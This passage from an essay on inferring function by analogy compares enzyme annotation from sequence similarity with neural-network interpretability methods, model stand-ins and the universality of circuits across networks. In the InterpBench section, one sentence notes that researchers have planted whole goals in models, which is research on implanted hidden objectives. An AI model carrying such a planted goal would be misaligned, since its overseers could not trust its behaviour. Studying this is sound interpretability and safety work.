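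A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. To compare two proteins, a program lines up their chains and calculates the percentage of positions where the amino acids match, called the sequence identity. This is a cleaner measure of overall resemblance than any Mill had, because the chain is already divided into positions, so nobody can raise the percentage by counting one similarity as four.

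Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. Biochemists give each reaction a four-part code, the Enzyme Commission (EC) number, which gets more specific from left to right. In 1.1.3.15, for example, the first three parts mean that the enzyme oxidises an alcohol group and passes the electrons to oxygen. The last part narrows this to a group of acids that includes lactic acid. Two enzymes that share only the first three parts do the same sort of chemistry, usually on different substances. The code describes what an enzyme can do, so it is closer to an input-output mapping than to a causal role in the cell.

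### How often the copied label is right

Gerlt and Babbitt (2000), in *Can sequence determine function?*, advised some scepticism about functions assigned from sequence alone, because related enzymes often catalyse different reactions. Most studies at the time still suggested that function could be inferred fairly safely above 50% sequence identity. Rost (2002), in *Enzyme Function Less Conserved than Anticipated*, argued that those studies had used overly biased or insufficient data. In his analysis, fewer than 30% of enzyme pairs above 50% identity had the same full EC number.

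An invented example shows how much such a bias can matter. Suppose a database contains one much-studied family of 100 enzymes that all do the same job, and ten obscure families of three enzymes each, in which no two do the same job. The large family yields 4,950 pairs and the small ones yield 30 in total. Function is conserved in 99.4% of all pairs, but the average rate across the eleven families is only 9%. Both figures are correct, but someone with a new enzyme from an obscure family would be badly misled by the higher one.

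Tian, Skolnick and Shakhnovich (2003), in *How Well is Enzyme Function Conserved*, corrected for the bias differently, by measuring how well each family conserved its function and averaging the results. Their findings were more optimistic than Rost's: 40% identity was enough to transfer the first three parts of the code with confidence, while transferring all four with at least 90% accuracy took more than 60%. They could also set a separate threshold for each family above which transfer made no errors, but this missed the true matches below it. The two studies seem to differ largely because they selected and grouped the enzymes differently, which makes it hard to set a single rule for how much resemblance is enough to infer function.

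In a newer assessment, *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes*, Price and Arkin (2024) used experiments on living mutant bacteria to infer the functions of 186 proteins that import nutrients or break them down. If bacteria that lack a protein grow poorly on one sugar but normally on most other nutrients, the protein probably handles that sugar. They then looked up each protein's closest relative in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate. The relative's label was right for 46 of the 47 proteins that were at least 80% identical to it, for 85% of those between 50% and 80%, and for 61% of those below 50%. This method failed to give even the right general type of function for only ten of the 186 proteins. Most of the other failures were about which substance the protein acts on.

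The one failure above 80% involved a protein that imports a sugar called fucose, while its relative's label lists other sugars. Price and Arkin think the relative's label is itself wrong and probably came from proteins less than half identical to the relative. If so, the prediction failed because the relative was mislabelled, even though the two proteins do closely resemble each other.

Close relatives with known functions are also scarce. In a random sample of bacterial proteins, Price and Arkin found that 28% were at least 40% identical to any protein with an experimentally known function. Copying a relative's function therefore works best for only a small part of the proteins people would like to use it on.

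Errors can spread when existing labels are used to assign new ones. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked more than 7,000 labels against 37 enzyme families that biochemists had studied in detail. In three databases that relied mostly on automatic labelling, the average error rate ranged from about 5% to 63% across six broad groups of enzymes. In Swiss-Prot, it was close to zero for most families. Schnoes and colleagues picked groups in which related enzymes catalyse different reactions, so proteins in general are probably easier to label. In 85% of the errors in the largest database, the evidence placed the protein only in a broad group, but the label gave it the function of one family within that group.

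They also found that about 40% of the relevant sequences submitted to that database in 2005 had wrong labels, up from almost none in 1993. One protein labeled "mandelate racemase" has all the amino acids it would need for a different reaction. Eleven close relatives have the same label, probably because someone copied it. A biologist who found all twelve might mistake the copied labels for independent evidence.

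The problem persists. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) compared the protein function labels in ten bacterial genomes before and after experts reviewed the published experiments. On average, the experts changed the stated function of about 13% of a genome's proteins (range 5% to 23%). Some of these proteins had no function listed beforehand, so not every change corrected an error. The 13% may also miss many errors, because the experts mostly corrected proteins that somebody had already studied.

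### Two pairs of proteins

Lysozyme, an enzyme in egg white and tears, kills bacteria by cutting the sugar chains in their walls. Alpha-lactalbumin, a protein in milk, is roughly 40% identical to lysozyme in sequence, folds into nearly the same shape, and almost certainly shares a common ancestor with it. But alpha-lactalbumin doesn't cut sugar chains. It attaches to another enzyme in the mammary gland and changes which sugar that enzyme accepts, so that the enzyme makes lactose.

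Lysozyme cuts its substrate with two acidic amino acids, a glutamate at position 35 and an aspartate at position 52. Alpha-lactalbumin has a different amino acid in place of that glutamate, which is a critical disanalogy in Bartha's terms. Someone who understood lysozyme could therefore have predicted, from one position out of more than 120, that alpha-lactalbumin would not work as a lysozyme.

The overall resemblance still gave a useful clue. Lysozyme breaks the same kind of link between sugars that alpha-lactalbumin helps to form, so a biochemist who guessed from the likeness that the milk protein had something to do with sugars would have been right. A more specific guess would have been wrong. Even much more closely related proteins can differ in function. Two duck proteins are more than 90% identical, but one is a working enzyme and the other has no enzyme activity.

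Chymotrypsin and subtilisin are the opposite case. Both enzymes digest protein, chymotrypsin in the intestines of mammals and subtilisin in the surroundings of certain soil bacteria that release it. Their sequences have no recognisable similarity and their chains fold quite differently, yet each has a serine, a histidine and an aspartate in almost exactly the same arrangement in space. The aspartate holds the histidine in position, the histidine takes a proton from the serine, and the serine then attacks the link between two amino acids in the target protein. Nearby atoms stabilise the negative charge that builds up, and the target's chain breaks.

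Along the chain, chymotrypsin has the histidine first, then the aspartate and the serine, whereas subtilisin has the aspartate before the histidine. This difference is good evidence that their shared catalytic arrangement evolved twice, rather than being inherited from a common ancestor.

Three matching amino acids out of more than two hundred add almost nothing to overall resemblance. They still support the conclusion that both enzymes cut proteins, because biochemists know what the three do together, and a protein that had no use for them would be unlikely to have them in that arrangement. But many enzymes that break down fats have the same trio, since the chemistry also works on the links in fats. The trio is strong evidence that an enzyme breaks bonds in this way, but weaker evidence about which bonds it breaks, because that depends on what fits into the pocket around the trio.

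### Matches at the active site

Textbooks use these two pairs because they are striking, so the pairs are a poor guide to how often specific resemblance correctly predicts function. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) ran a less selective test in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*. They took 122 proteins labelled 1.1.3.15, managed to produce 65 of them in usable form, and tested whether those 65 had the labelled function. They concluded that at least 78% of the proteins with that label in one large database were mislabelled. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* (2025) reports that a newer labelling program did not assign that label to 86% of the same proteins.

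About four-fifths of the proteins were less than 25% identical to any tested enzyme of the class, so their labels were based on very little resemblance. That alarming figure is therefore a poor measure of how often labels based on close resemblance are wrong.

The more useful result concerns 24 proteins that did belong to the right family. In enzymes of this class, seven particular amino acids hold the target and carry out the reaction. Fourteen of the 24 proteins worked, and 12 of those had all seven. Of the ten that didn't work, two had all seven. This gives a measured likelihood ratio for a specific match:

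P(all seven | works) / P(all seven | doesn't work) = (12/14) / (2/10) ≈ 4.3

In this sample, finding all seven amino acids raises the probability that a protein works from 58% to 86%. In a group where only 20% of proteins work, the same match would raise it to 52%. The sample is small, and some of the inactive proteins may have folded badly in the laboratory. The match also has the same limitation as the trio in chymotrypsin, because related enzymes that pass electrons to something other than oxygen have the same seven amino acids.

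Some recent programs compare only the working parts of proteins. In *Investigating enzyme function by geometric matching of catalytic motifs* (2026), a program that matches the positions of three or four catalytic amino acids could still distinguish correct matches from false ones when the proteins were less than 20% identical. It was more selective than comparisons of whole sequences or structures. *Protein functional site annotation using local structure embeddings* (2025) describes another program that uses local structure. It failed to give an answer more often than two rival programs did, but its answers were more likely to get all four parts of the code right.

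A match at exactly the right place can still leave the causal role uncertain. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) examines 453 predictions that a machine-learning program made about proteins of unknown function in the bacterium *E. coli*. It judges 37% correct, though most of those functions were already in a public database, and 54% inconsistent with the existing evidence. One prediction was that the protein YciO does the same job as its relative TsaC, which carries out the first step in chemically modifying certain RNA molecules.

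YciO shares most of the amino acids that TsaC uses to catalyze its reaction, and it does catalyze that reaction in a test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly. In living cells it does not perform TsaC's function. It also has a large positively charged patch that TsaC lacks, which suggests that it may handle a different kind of RNA. So the resemblance correctly pointed to a reaction that YciO can carry out, though only barely, but was misleading about its role in the cell. Similarly, an edge unit could easily have a measurable effect on a contour detector even though the network hardly relies on that effect.

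### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Biochemists can check their conclusions about an enzyme's function because that function is a reaction they can measure. Neuroscientists often have no such check on their conclusions about a brain area. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a microprocessor, whose workings were already known.

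Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's video games. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and worked out every connection among its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. The simulation built from this work was accurate enough to run the original games. Engineers know what each part of the chip does, from single transistors up to the units that add and store numbers. Jonas and Kording set that knowledge aside and studied the simulated chip as they would an animal, treating *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its behaviours.

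"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed each of a chip's transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Some of these were needed for only one game, so a reader could easily conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors.

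Jonas and Kording describe this finding as "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as one that adds two binary digits, and only one of the games happens to need a certain circuit while starting up. With three different games, the same transistor might have seemed specific to *Pac-Man* or seemed to do nothing.

The chip can't start *Donkey Kong* without the transistor. On Cummins's account, that even gives the transistor a causal role of a sort, but it doesn't describe what the transistor contributes. Removing each part in turn was a clean intervention, but it suggested functions that no engineer would accept. Jonas and Kording point out that they would have learned more from the removals if they could have made the chip perform a single operation over and over. A researcher who ablates the edge unit and tests the network on ordinary photographs has the same problem,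 because labelling a photograph uses nearly everything the network can do.

Jonas and Kording also measured what individual transistors respond to. They treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted how often it happened against the brightness of the latest point on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. The paper shows five examples, and Jonas and Kording know that none is directly concerned with the brightness of that point. They suspect that the pattern reflects differences between stages of the game. This is about as close to the edge unit as a chip can come. These transistors respond selectively to a visual property, as neurons that handle visual information do, but it would be wrong to infer that their function is to process that property.

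Other methods gave mixed results. The average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms similar to those in brain recordings, but in the chip they are just a by-product of its computations. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some of them followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but finding them did little to explain how the chip processes information. A method for detecting influence between regions found some true connections but missed an obvious one while the chip was running *Pitfall*.

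If a brain and a 1970s chip look alike on some measure, similarity on that measure can't be good evidence that two systems work in the same way. It is harder to say what the study shows about brains. Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ greatly from processors and that people should be careful about generalising from one to the other, but they see little reason to expect the methods to do better on a brain. That is itself an argument from analogy. One could reply that a chip built to run any program has unusually general parts, while evolution may have made the parts of a brain more specialised. The reply has some force, but it needs evidence that brains are specialised in the relevant way, and much of that evidence comes from the same methods.

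### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers who want a fairer test for methods that they use on neural networks can build a network whose workings they know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a program that translates short, human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. No training is involved. For example, someone might write code that reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far were an "x". One part of the compiled network gives each letter a mark m, which is 1 for an "x" and 0 for anything else. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position i:

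fraction at i = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mᵢ) / i

The researcher knows which head does the averaging before she runs any analysis. If her method picks out a different head, or describes this one as an "x" detector, she can mark that result wrong.

*Tracr* also suggests a way to use compiled parts inside a trained network. A researcher who thinks she knows what a part computes can build a replacement from code that does exactly that and swap it in. If the network still behaves as before, on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones, her account is probably right or close to it. This test is much more demanding than checking whether response patterns look alike, because the replacement has to perform the part's function in the network.

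Compiled weights look nothing like those that training produces, so other researchers have planted known circuits in networks that they train by gradient descent. They start with a program P that computes some intermediate value V, and choose a part of the network N that is to carry V. During training they run the network on one input, a, but give the chosen part the activity it had on another input, b. The loss rewards the network for producing what the program would produce if V alone came from b:

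N(a, with the part's activity from b) = P(a, with V from b)

InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, adds the requirement that swapping activity outside the planted circuit should leave the output unchanged. Each network has a known circuit and weights that came from training. But unlike ordinary training, this training pushes the network to keep each step in its own place. Researchers have similarly planted whole goals in models.

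### Stand-ins that match and then diverge

A researcher can also make a better-understood system out of the opaque one. She simplifies a trained network until she can follow what it does, checks that the simplified version still gives the same outputs, and treats her account of it as an account of the original. The two resemble each other very closely, since the simplified version is a copy of the original with some of the detail removed.

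Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified versions of a transformer behave like the original. They trained transformers to complete computer code and to handle strings of balanced brackets, then simplified the networks' internal activity by keeping only a few of its main directions or by sorting it into clusters. In these tasks, they could set aside test cases that follow the same rules as the training cases but differ systematically, such as strings with more deeply nested brackets. The simplified versions consistently matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on new ones.

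In some cases the original network handled the new inputs and the stand-in failed, while in others the stand-in did better. The second result may be more troubling in practice, because researchers hope to find a stand-in that follows a tidy rule. A researcher who finds one could conclude that the network learned the rule, when it actually relies on something that fails outside its training data.

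*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example of how a stand-in for a network can lose something important. A small network had learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the network's activity varied most, the simplified network still got the easy property right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard property began to improve only when they kept at least four directions.

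Researchers often judge a simplification by how much of the variation in activity it preserves. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each of n directions, from largest to smallest, then keeping k of them preserves the share

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the easy property accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's activity and the hard one for 5%. A stand-in that keeps only the easy property would reproduce 95% of the variation but fail at half of the network's task. The share of variation reproduced measures overall resemblance, and it weights each direction without regard to how much the output depends on it. Sequence identity has the same problem in a milder form with alpha-lactalbumin, since it counts the missing glutamate as one position like any other.

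### Constructed networks as sources for trained ones

Someone who trusts a method on a language model because it found the right head in a compiled transformer is also arguing from analogy, and infers that the method's reliability carries over. The two networks are very similar overall, because they consist of the same kinds of layers and perform the same operations.

On Bartha's approach, we should ask what the method's success depended on. In a standard compiled network, each variable has its own separate directions, each step happens in one place, and there are no spare copies. Trained networks often pack several features into overlapping directions, and when a researcher removes one part, others may take over. A method that works only when variables are separated would do very well on the compiled network and poorly on the trained one. *Tracr* acknowledges that its networks lack realism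 and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

Failure on a constructed network is probably more informative than success. A method that can't find the averaging head in a transformer with a handful of parts is unlikely to find the corresponding head among billions of weights. But if a method was designed around the statistics of trained activity, the many exact zeros in compiled activity could make it fail for reasons that don't apply to any trained network. Researchers can check for this by adding realistic complications one at a time, such as forcing two variables to share a direction, and seeing when the method starts to make mistakes.

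To settle this, researchers would have to score the same methods on constructed and trained networks. They would need to establish what the parts of some trained networks do without relying on the methods under test. They could use a few small networks that people have worked out by hand. In larger ones, they could work out what each proposed function predicts, as Hu and colleagues recommend, and count how many predictions hold up when they edit the network and try unfamiliar inputs. If a dozen methods ranked in roughly the same order on both kinds of network, with similar error rates, constructed networks would be good for judging methods. If a method found 90% of planted circuits but only 40% of its claims about trained networks held up, its benchmark score would be of little use to the engineer in the orchard.

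Experience with enzymes suggests three precautions. Researchers should choose the parts at random, because the parts already explained are likely to be the easy ones, just as much-studied families inflated the early estimates for proteins. They should score broad claims ("this unit helps to process edges") separately from exact ones ("this unit helps to build outlines"), since broad claims about enzymes held up at much lower levels of resemblance. They should also expect results to vary between kinds of network, as they did between families of enzymes, so a good result on small language models might not be much evidence about an image network.

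## Whether separately trained networks share functions

For most opaque networks, the closest available source for an analogy is another network. Two image networks can have the same design, learn from the same photographs and differ only in the seed, which sets the random starting values of their weights. Unlike rats and mice, they have no common ancestor, so if they share functions, it is presumably because similar training leads to similar solutions.

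*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks, including this one: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Researchers call this the universality hypothesis. The usual reason for believing it is that networks with similar data and objectives face the same problem, so gradient descent should tend to find the same good solutions. *Zoom In* argues more by extension from the widely accepted finding that the first layer of an image network learns to detect edges. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would hardly be surprising to find the same ones in many networks, connected in the same ways.

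If the hypothesis that separately trained networks share functions is true in a strong form, researchers could catalogue features once and use the catalogue for each new network, as chemists do with elements. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important networks one at a time and, as Olah and colleagues put it, hope those networks stop changing every year. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) treat the hypothesis as unproven and add that it might let researchers apply what they learn from toy networks to the largest ones.

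### Curves in four image networks

Olah and colleagues found units that respond to curves in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, four image networks with different designs. They also found units that respond when one side of an image patch is finely detailed and the other is smooth, which helps locate an object against a blurred background. Some such low-level features appeared even in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual photographs of objects. This last result is the most useful because, without it, the shared training photographs could explain the match.

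This evidence compares networks only by their input-output mappings. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues also traced the curve detectors' output to later units for circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Showing that the units have the same causal role in other networks would require the same tracing in each one. Olah and colleagues call their comparative evidence "anecdotal" and say it might mislead, since a unit that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures.

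The features found to recur across networks are the ones we should most expect to recur. Detecting curves is useful for nearly any task with photographs, so finding curve detectors in four networks is weak evidence that the networks share anything more specialised. Olah and colleagues leave open whether features in general recur or mainly low-level ones.

### Heads that continue a repeated phrase

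In language models, the best-known candidate for a universal part is the induction head, an attention head that helps the model continue a phrase it has already seen. Suppose a story mentions "Tamsin Okoro" once, and a page later the model reaches "Tamsin" again. The model can then predict "Okoro" in three steps.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head looks back from each word to the word before it and records what it finds. The list of numbers for "Okoro" now includes the information that "Tamsin" came just before.
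2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the second "Tamsin" and searches for a position whose list records a preceding "Tamsin". It finds "Okoro".
3. The induction head copies information about "Okoro" forward, which raises the probability that "Okoro" comes next.

The name needn't have appeared in the model's training data. Language models are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and text is full of repetition, so gradient descent would favour this circuit in almost any of them.

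Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, reviews evidence that induction heads do recur in models of various sizes. The harder question is what makes two parts of different models "the same", and Trott distinguishes five axes on which they might correspond:

- **Functional:** they meet the same definition of a function, wherever they are.
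- **Developmental:** they appear at about the same point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other parts in the same way, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to a particular region or structure in the space of possible weights or activity.

In Trott's view, only the functional match is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits carry out the same function. The other matches can make us more confident that the functional match holds. Exact position is a poor guide because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their connections, wouldn't change what the model does.

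Trott then measured when and where previous-token heads form in Pythia, a family of language models released for research. The experiment used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with saved copies from 16 points in training. Each copy read sentences from a set of ten stories. For each head and sentence, Trott calculated

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

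where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to token j. An R of 0.8 means that on average 80% of the head's attention goes to the token just before.

Models of all four sizes developed strong attention to the previous token at about the same point in training, after roughly a thousand steps, or two billion tokens of text. When Trott tracked each model's highest score through training, the curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The layer in which the heads formed was much less consistent. In the smallest models it tended to be either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes the heads showed only some tendency to form in the middle layers.

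Larger models also developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The higher peaks may partly reflect the measure, because larger models have more heads and the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. More importantly, Trott measured where the heads direct their attention without testing their causal roles, and acknowledges that this does not establish what they contribute to the model's predictions.

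Evidence about causal roles comes from a task in which a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Researchers have identified the circuits that lead models to answer "Mary". In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models and found that they developed similarly at different sizes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, report that the circuit for this task was consistent across Pythia's sizes, although larger models used more components. But it differed from the circuit other researchers had found in two sizes of GPT-2, an earlier language model. Both families learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, so a similar objective was not enough to produce the same circuit.

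### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter test, because researchers can try to work out a network's entire procedure. In modular addition, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a 59-hour clock. Many of the networks learned to arrange the numbers in a circle, but apparently found the answer in two different ways.

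The first method, called the Clock, adds angles. For example, to add 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30°, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°. That is a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1.

The second method, the Pizza, averages the positions of the two numbers. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, at 15°, halfway between 12 and 1. For 6 + 7, which also equals 1, the midpoint is near the rim on the opposite side, at 195°. Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, as do those of all other pairs that add up to 1. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line, or thin pizza slice around it, contains the midpoint.

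The Pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. A 59-hour clock has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers still cause trouble. The networks get round this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair far apart on one circle may be close together on another.

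If w is the angle for one hour, the two methods give each candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer normally has the highest score under either formula, but the extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart a and b are. It is 0.97 for 6 + 7 and 0.26 for 10 + 3, so a Pizza network should be more confident about the first sum, while a Clock network should be equally confident about both. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by their outputs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one of their networks to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

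The method a network learned depended on its design. The Clock has to multiply, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention and saw a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, which required stronger attention in wider networks. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods, and only about a third of the one-layer networks that mastered the task had circular arrangements. The networks used different methods for the same task and answered every test sum correctly, so they looked like a clear counterexample to universality.

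### Whether it was really two algorithms

Two later papers dispute the counterexample. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, one can work out that the answer leaves remainder 1 when divided by either 3 or 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that meets both conditions is 1.

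The networks use a looser method, which also works for a prime number of hours such as 59. Each group of units narrows the answer to a neighbourhood on one circle, and the network combines several circles until one candidate stands out. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler designs. In all of them, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours.

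Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and doubt that networks learn the Clock in practice. They took trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues and analyzed all the units that used the same circle as a group. If the Clock network added angles before passing the result to these units, the units' inputs should lie on the rim of a circle. The inputs instead filled a disc, as averages would, and the disc accounted for more than 99% of their variation. It looked nearly identical to the disc in the Pizza network.

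This is good evidence that the networks are more alike than they first seemed, though the two replies share several authors and so are not fully independent. Networks that are similar at this stage can also still differ later on. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles in each of their two main networks, the supposed Clock still got every sum right, while the Pizza's accuracy fell to 91.4%. A researcher can learn from either network whether both combine several circles, but has to know which network is damaged to predict which sums it will get wrong.

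### The same method with different parts

Modular addition is the simplest of a large family of tasks that mathematicians call group operations. Another is combining shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and the network has to find the single shuffle that has the same result as two in a row. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks of two designs on seven groups. They concluded that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiply the two matrices and read off the answer.

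Several different sets of matrices can serve this purpose, and which sets the networks used, and how many, varied across 50 runs on five-card shuffles that differed only in the seed. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained networks have the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. Their claims concern causal roles because they also tested the effect of removing parts of the activity. In one network, deleting the product of the main set of matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while deleting activity they classify as noise did not raise the loss.

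Even the weak conclusion depends on identifying the networks' method correctly. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reports no evidence that the networks multiply matrices in the way this account requires. It proposes instead that they sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the third card to the top. The two descriptions are mathematically related, so a network that uses cosets will also have activity that fits the matrices well. To decide between them, researchers need a test whose result depends on which description is correct, such as a direct search for the multiplication step.

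Individual units in language models vary even more than these sets of matrices. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and looked for units that were consistently active on the same text. Only 1–5% of units had such a counterpart in the other models. This tests only input-output mappings, and it may underestimate what the models share, because a comparison of single units will miss a feature that two models spread over different combinations of units. Still, a researcher who explains a randomly chosen unit in one GPT-2 model should not expect to find that unit in the next.

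### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Comparing all the activity in a layer avoids this difficulty with single units. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become larger and more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They reasoned that few representations suit a very wide range of tasks, that larger networks are more likely to find them, and that training favours simple solutions.

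Huh and colleagues' main measure compares nearest neighbours in two networks. Given a picture of a heron, for example, a researcher would find the ten other pictures that produce the most similar activity in one network, do the same in the second, and count how many pictures are on both lists. For a language model, the researcher replaces each picture with a caption. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more closely with image networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. They acknowledged that it is unclear whether this is strong or weak agreement.

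Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in 2026 that some of the apparent convergence comes from the measures. Many scores tend to rise as networks get larger, even when the networks have nothing in common. For example, a formula that predicts one network's activity from another's on 200 sentences can usually fit perfectly if it has 200 or more adjustable weights for each unit it predicts, even if the activity is random. To estimate how high each score would be by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which input in one network was paired with which input in the other. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence disappeared on measures of overall geometry, but the similarity in which items were close neighbours remained. That supports a weaker hypothesis, that networks represent the same items as similar without sharing an overall geometry.

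Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that better performance brings better internal representations. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some had evolved over many generations as people chose the pictures they liked, and others were trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the internal representations were very different. Two networks both trained by gradient descent on similar data may well be more alike than these.

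Even if representations converge, the networks may compute differently. A representation is the information available at some stage, and two networks can do different things with it. Zhong and colleagues' two methods start with the same circle of numbers, so comparing two networks at that stage would show a perfect match even if they then used different methods.

### Testing for a shared interpretation

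Sun and Toneva developed a test for whether two networks solve a task by the same method, without having to specify the method first. They find the parts of each network that don't affect its performance on the task, then alter those parts to produce variants that should still use the original method. They check whether the activity of two variants of the first network is more similar to each other or to that of the second network, and repeat the comparison starting from the second network.

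If the two networks use the same method, a network's own variants should be the closer match only about half the time. If the methods differ, they should nearly always be closer. Sun and Toneva turn this into a score:

score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Here n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is the number of comparisons in which a network's own variant was the closer match. Over ten rounds, the score is 1 if s is 10 out of 20 and 0 if s is 20 out of 20. Because the test compares two matches to find the closer one, it relies less on the absolute size of a similarity score, which Gröger and colleagues found to be unreliable.

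Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks they had given known methods. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same method had high scores. Pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, while pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. So the test also seems to detect partial similarity between methods.

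On the sentences about John and Mary, the average scores within the two families of language models were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2. These scores agree with the circuits that other researchers had already found. They also suggest that someone who wanted to know how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights handles these sentences could study one with 160 million. Sun and Toneva could not explain some exceptions, including a relatively high score between the 160-million-weight Pythia and one of the GPT-2 models.

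The test requires prior knowledge of the models. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva used published work on which parts of each model matter for the task, so they already knew a good deal about the larger model. The test also covers only one task at a time, so a high score on sentences about John and Mary is no reason to think that the two models do arithmetic in the same way.

### What would predict a successful transfer

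An engineer with a well-understood network and a new one needs to know which resemblances between them make it likely that a part has the same role in both. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) came closest to testing this in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 400 networks on each of three simple tasks. In one, the network received a "ready" signal and then a "set" signal, and had to wait for the same interval again before producing a "go" signal.

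Although the networks performed the tasks equally well, they fell into a handful of types. Some types were easy to tell apart only on intervals longer than any in training. One network, for example, gave the "go" signal before "set" had arrived, because it used the same internal countdown for both waits. The networks' activity on ordinary trials partly predicted their type, so some resemblances were informative even without the unusual trials. An earlier study of other tasks had found that networks of different designs mostly shared their underlying computation. Turner and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the choice of tasks and to their own use of unexpected inputs.

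A fuller experiment would vary the seed, training data, objective, size and design separately. The researcher would choose parts of one network at random and establish their causal roles by intervention. For each part, she would find the best match in a second network, predict what should happen when she alters it, and then check, using unfamiliar inputs as well as ordinary ones. She could then fit an equation such as

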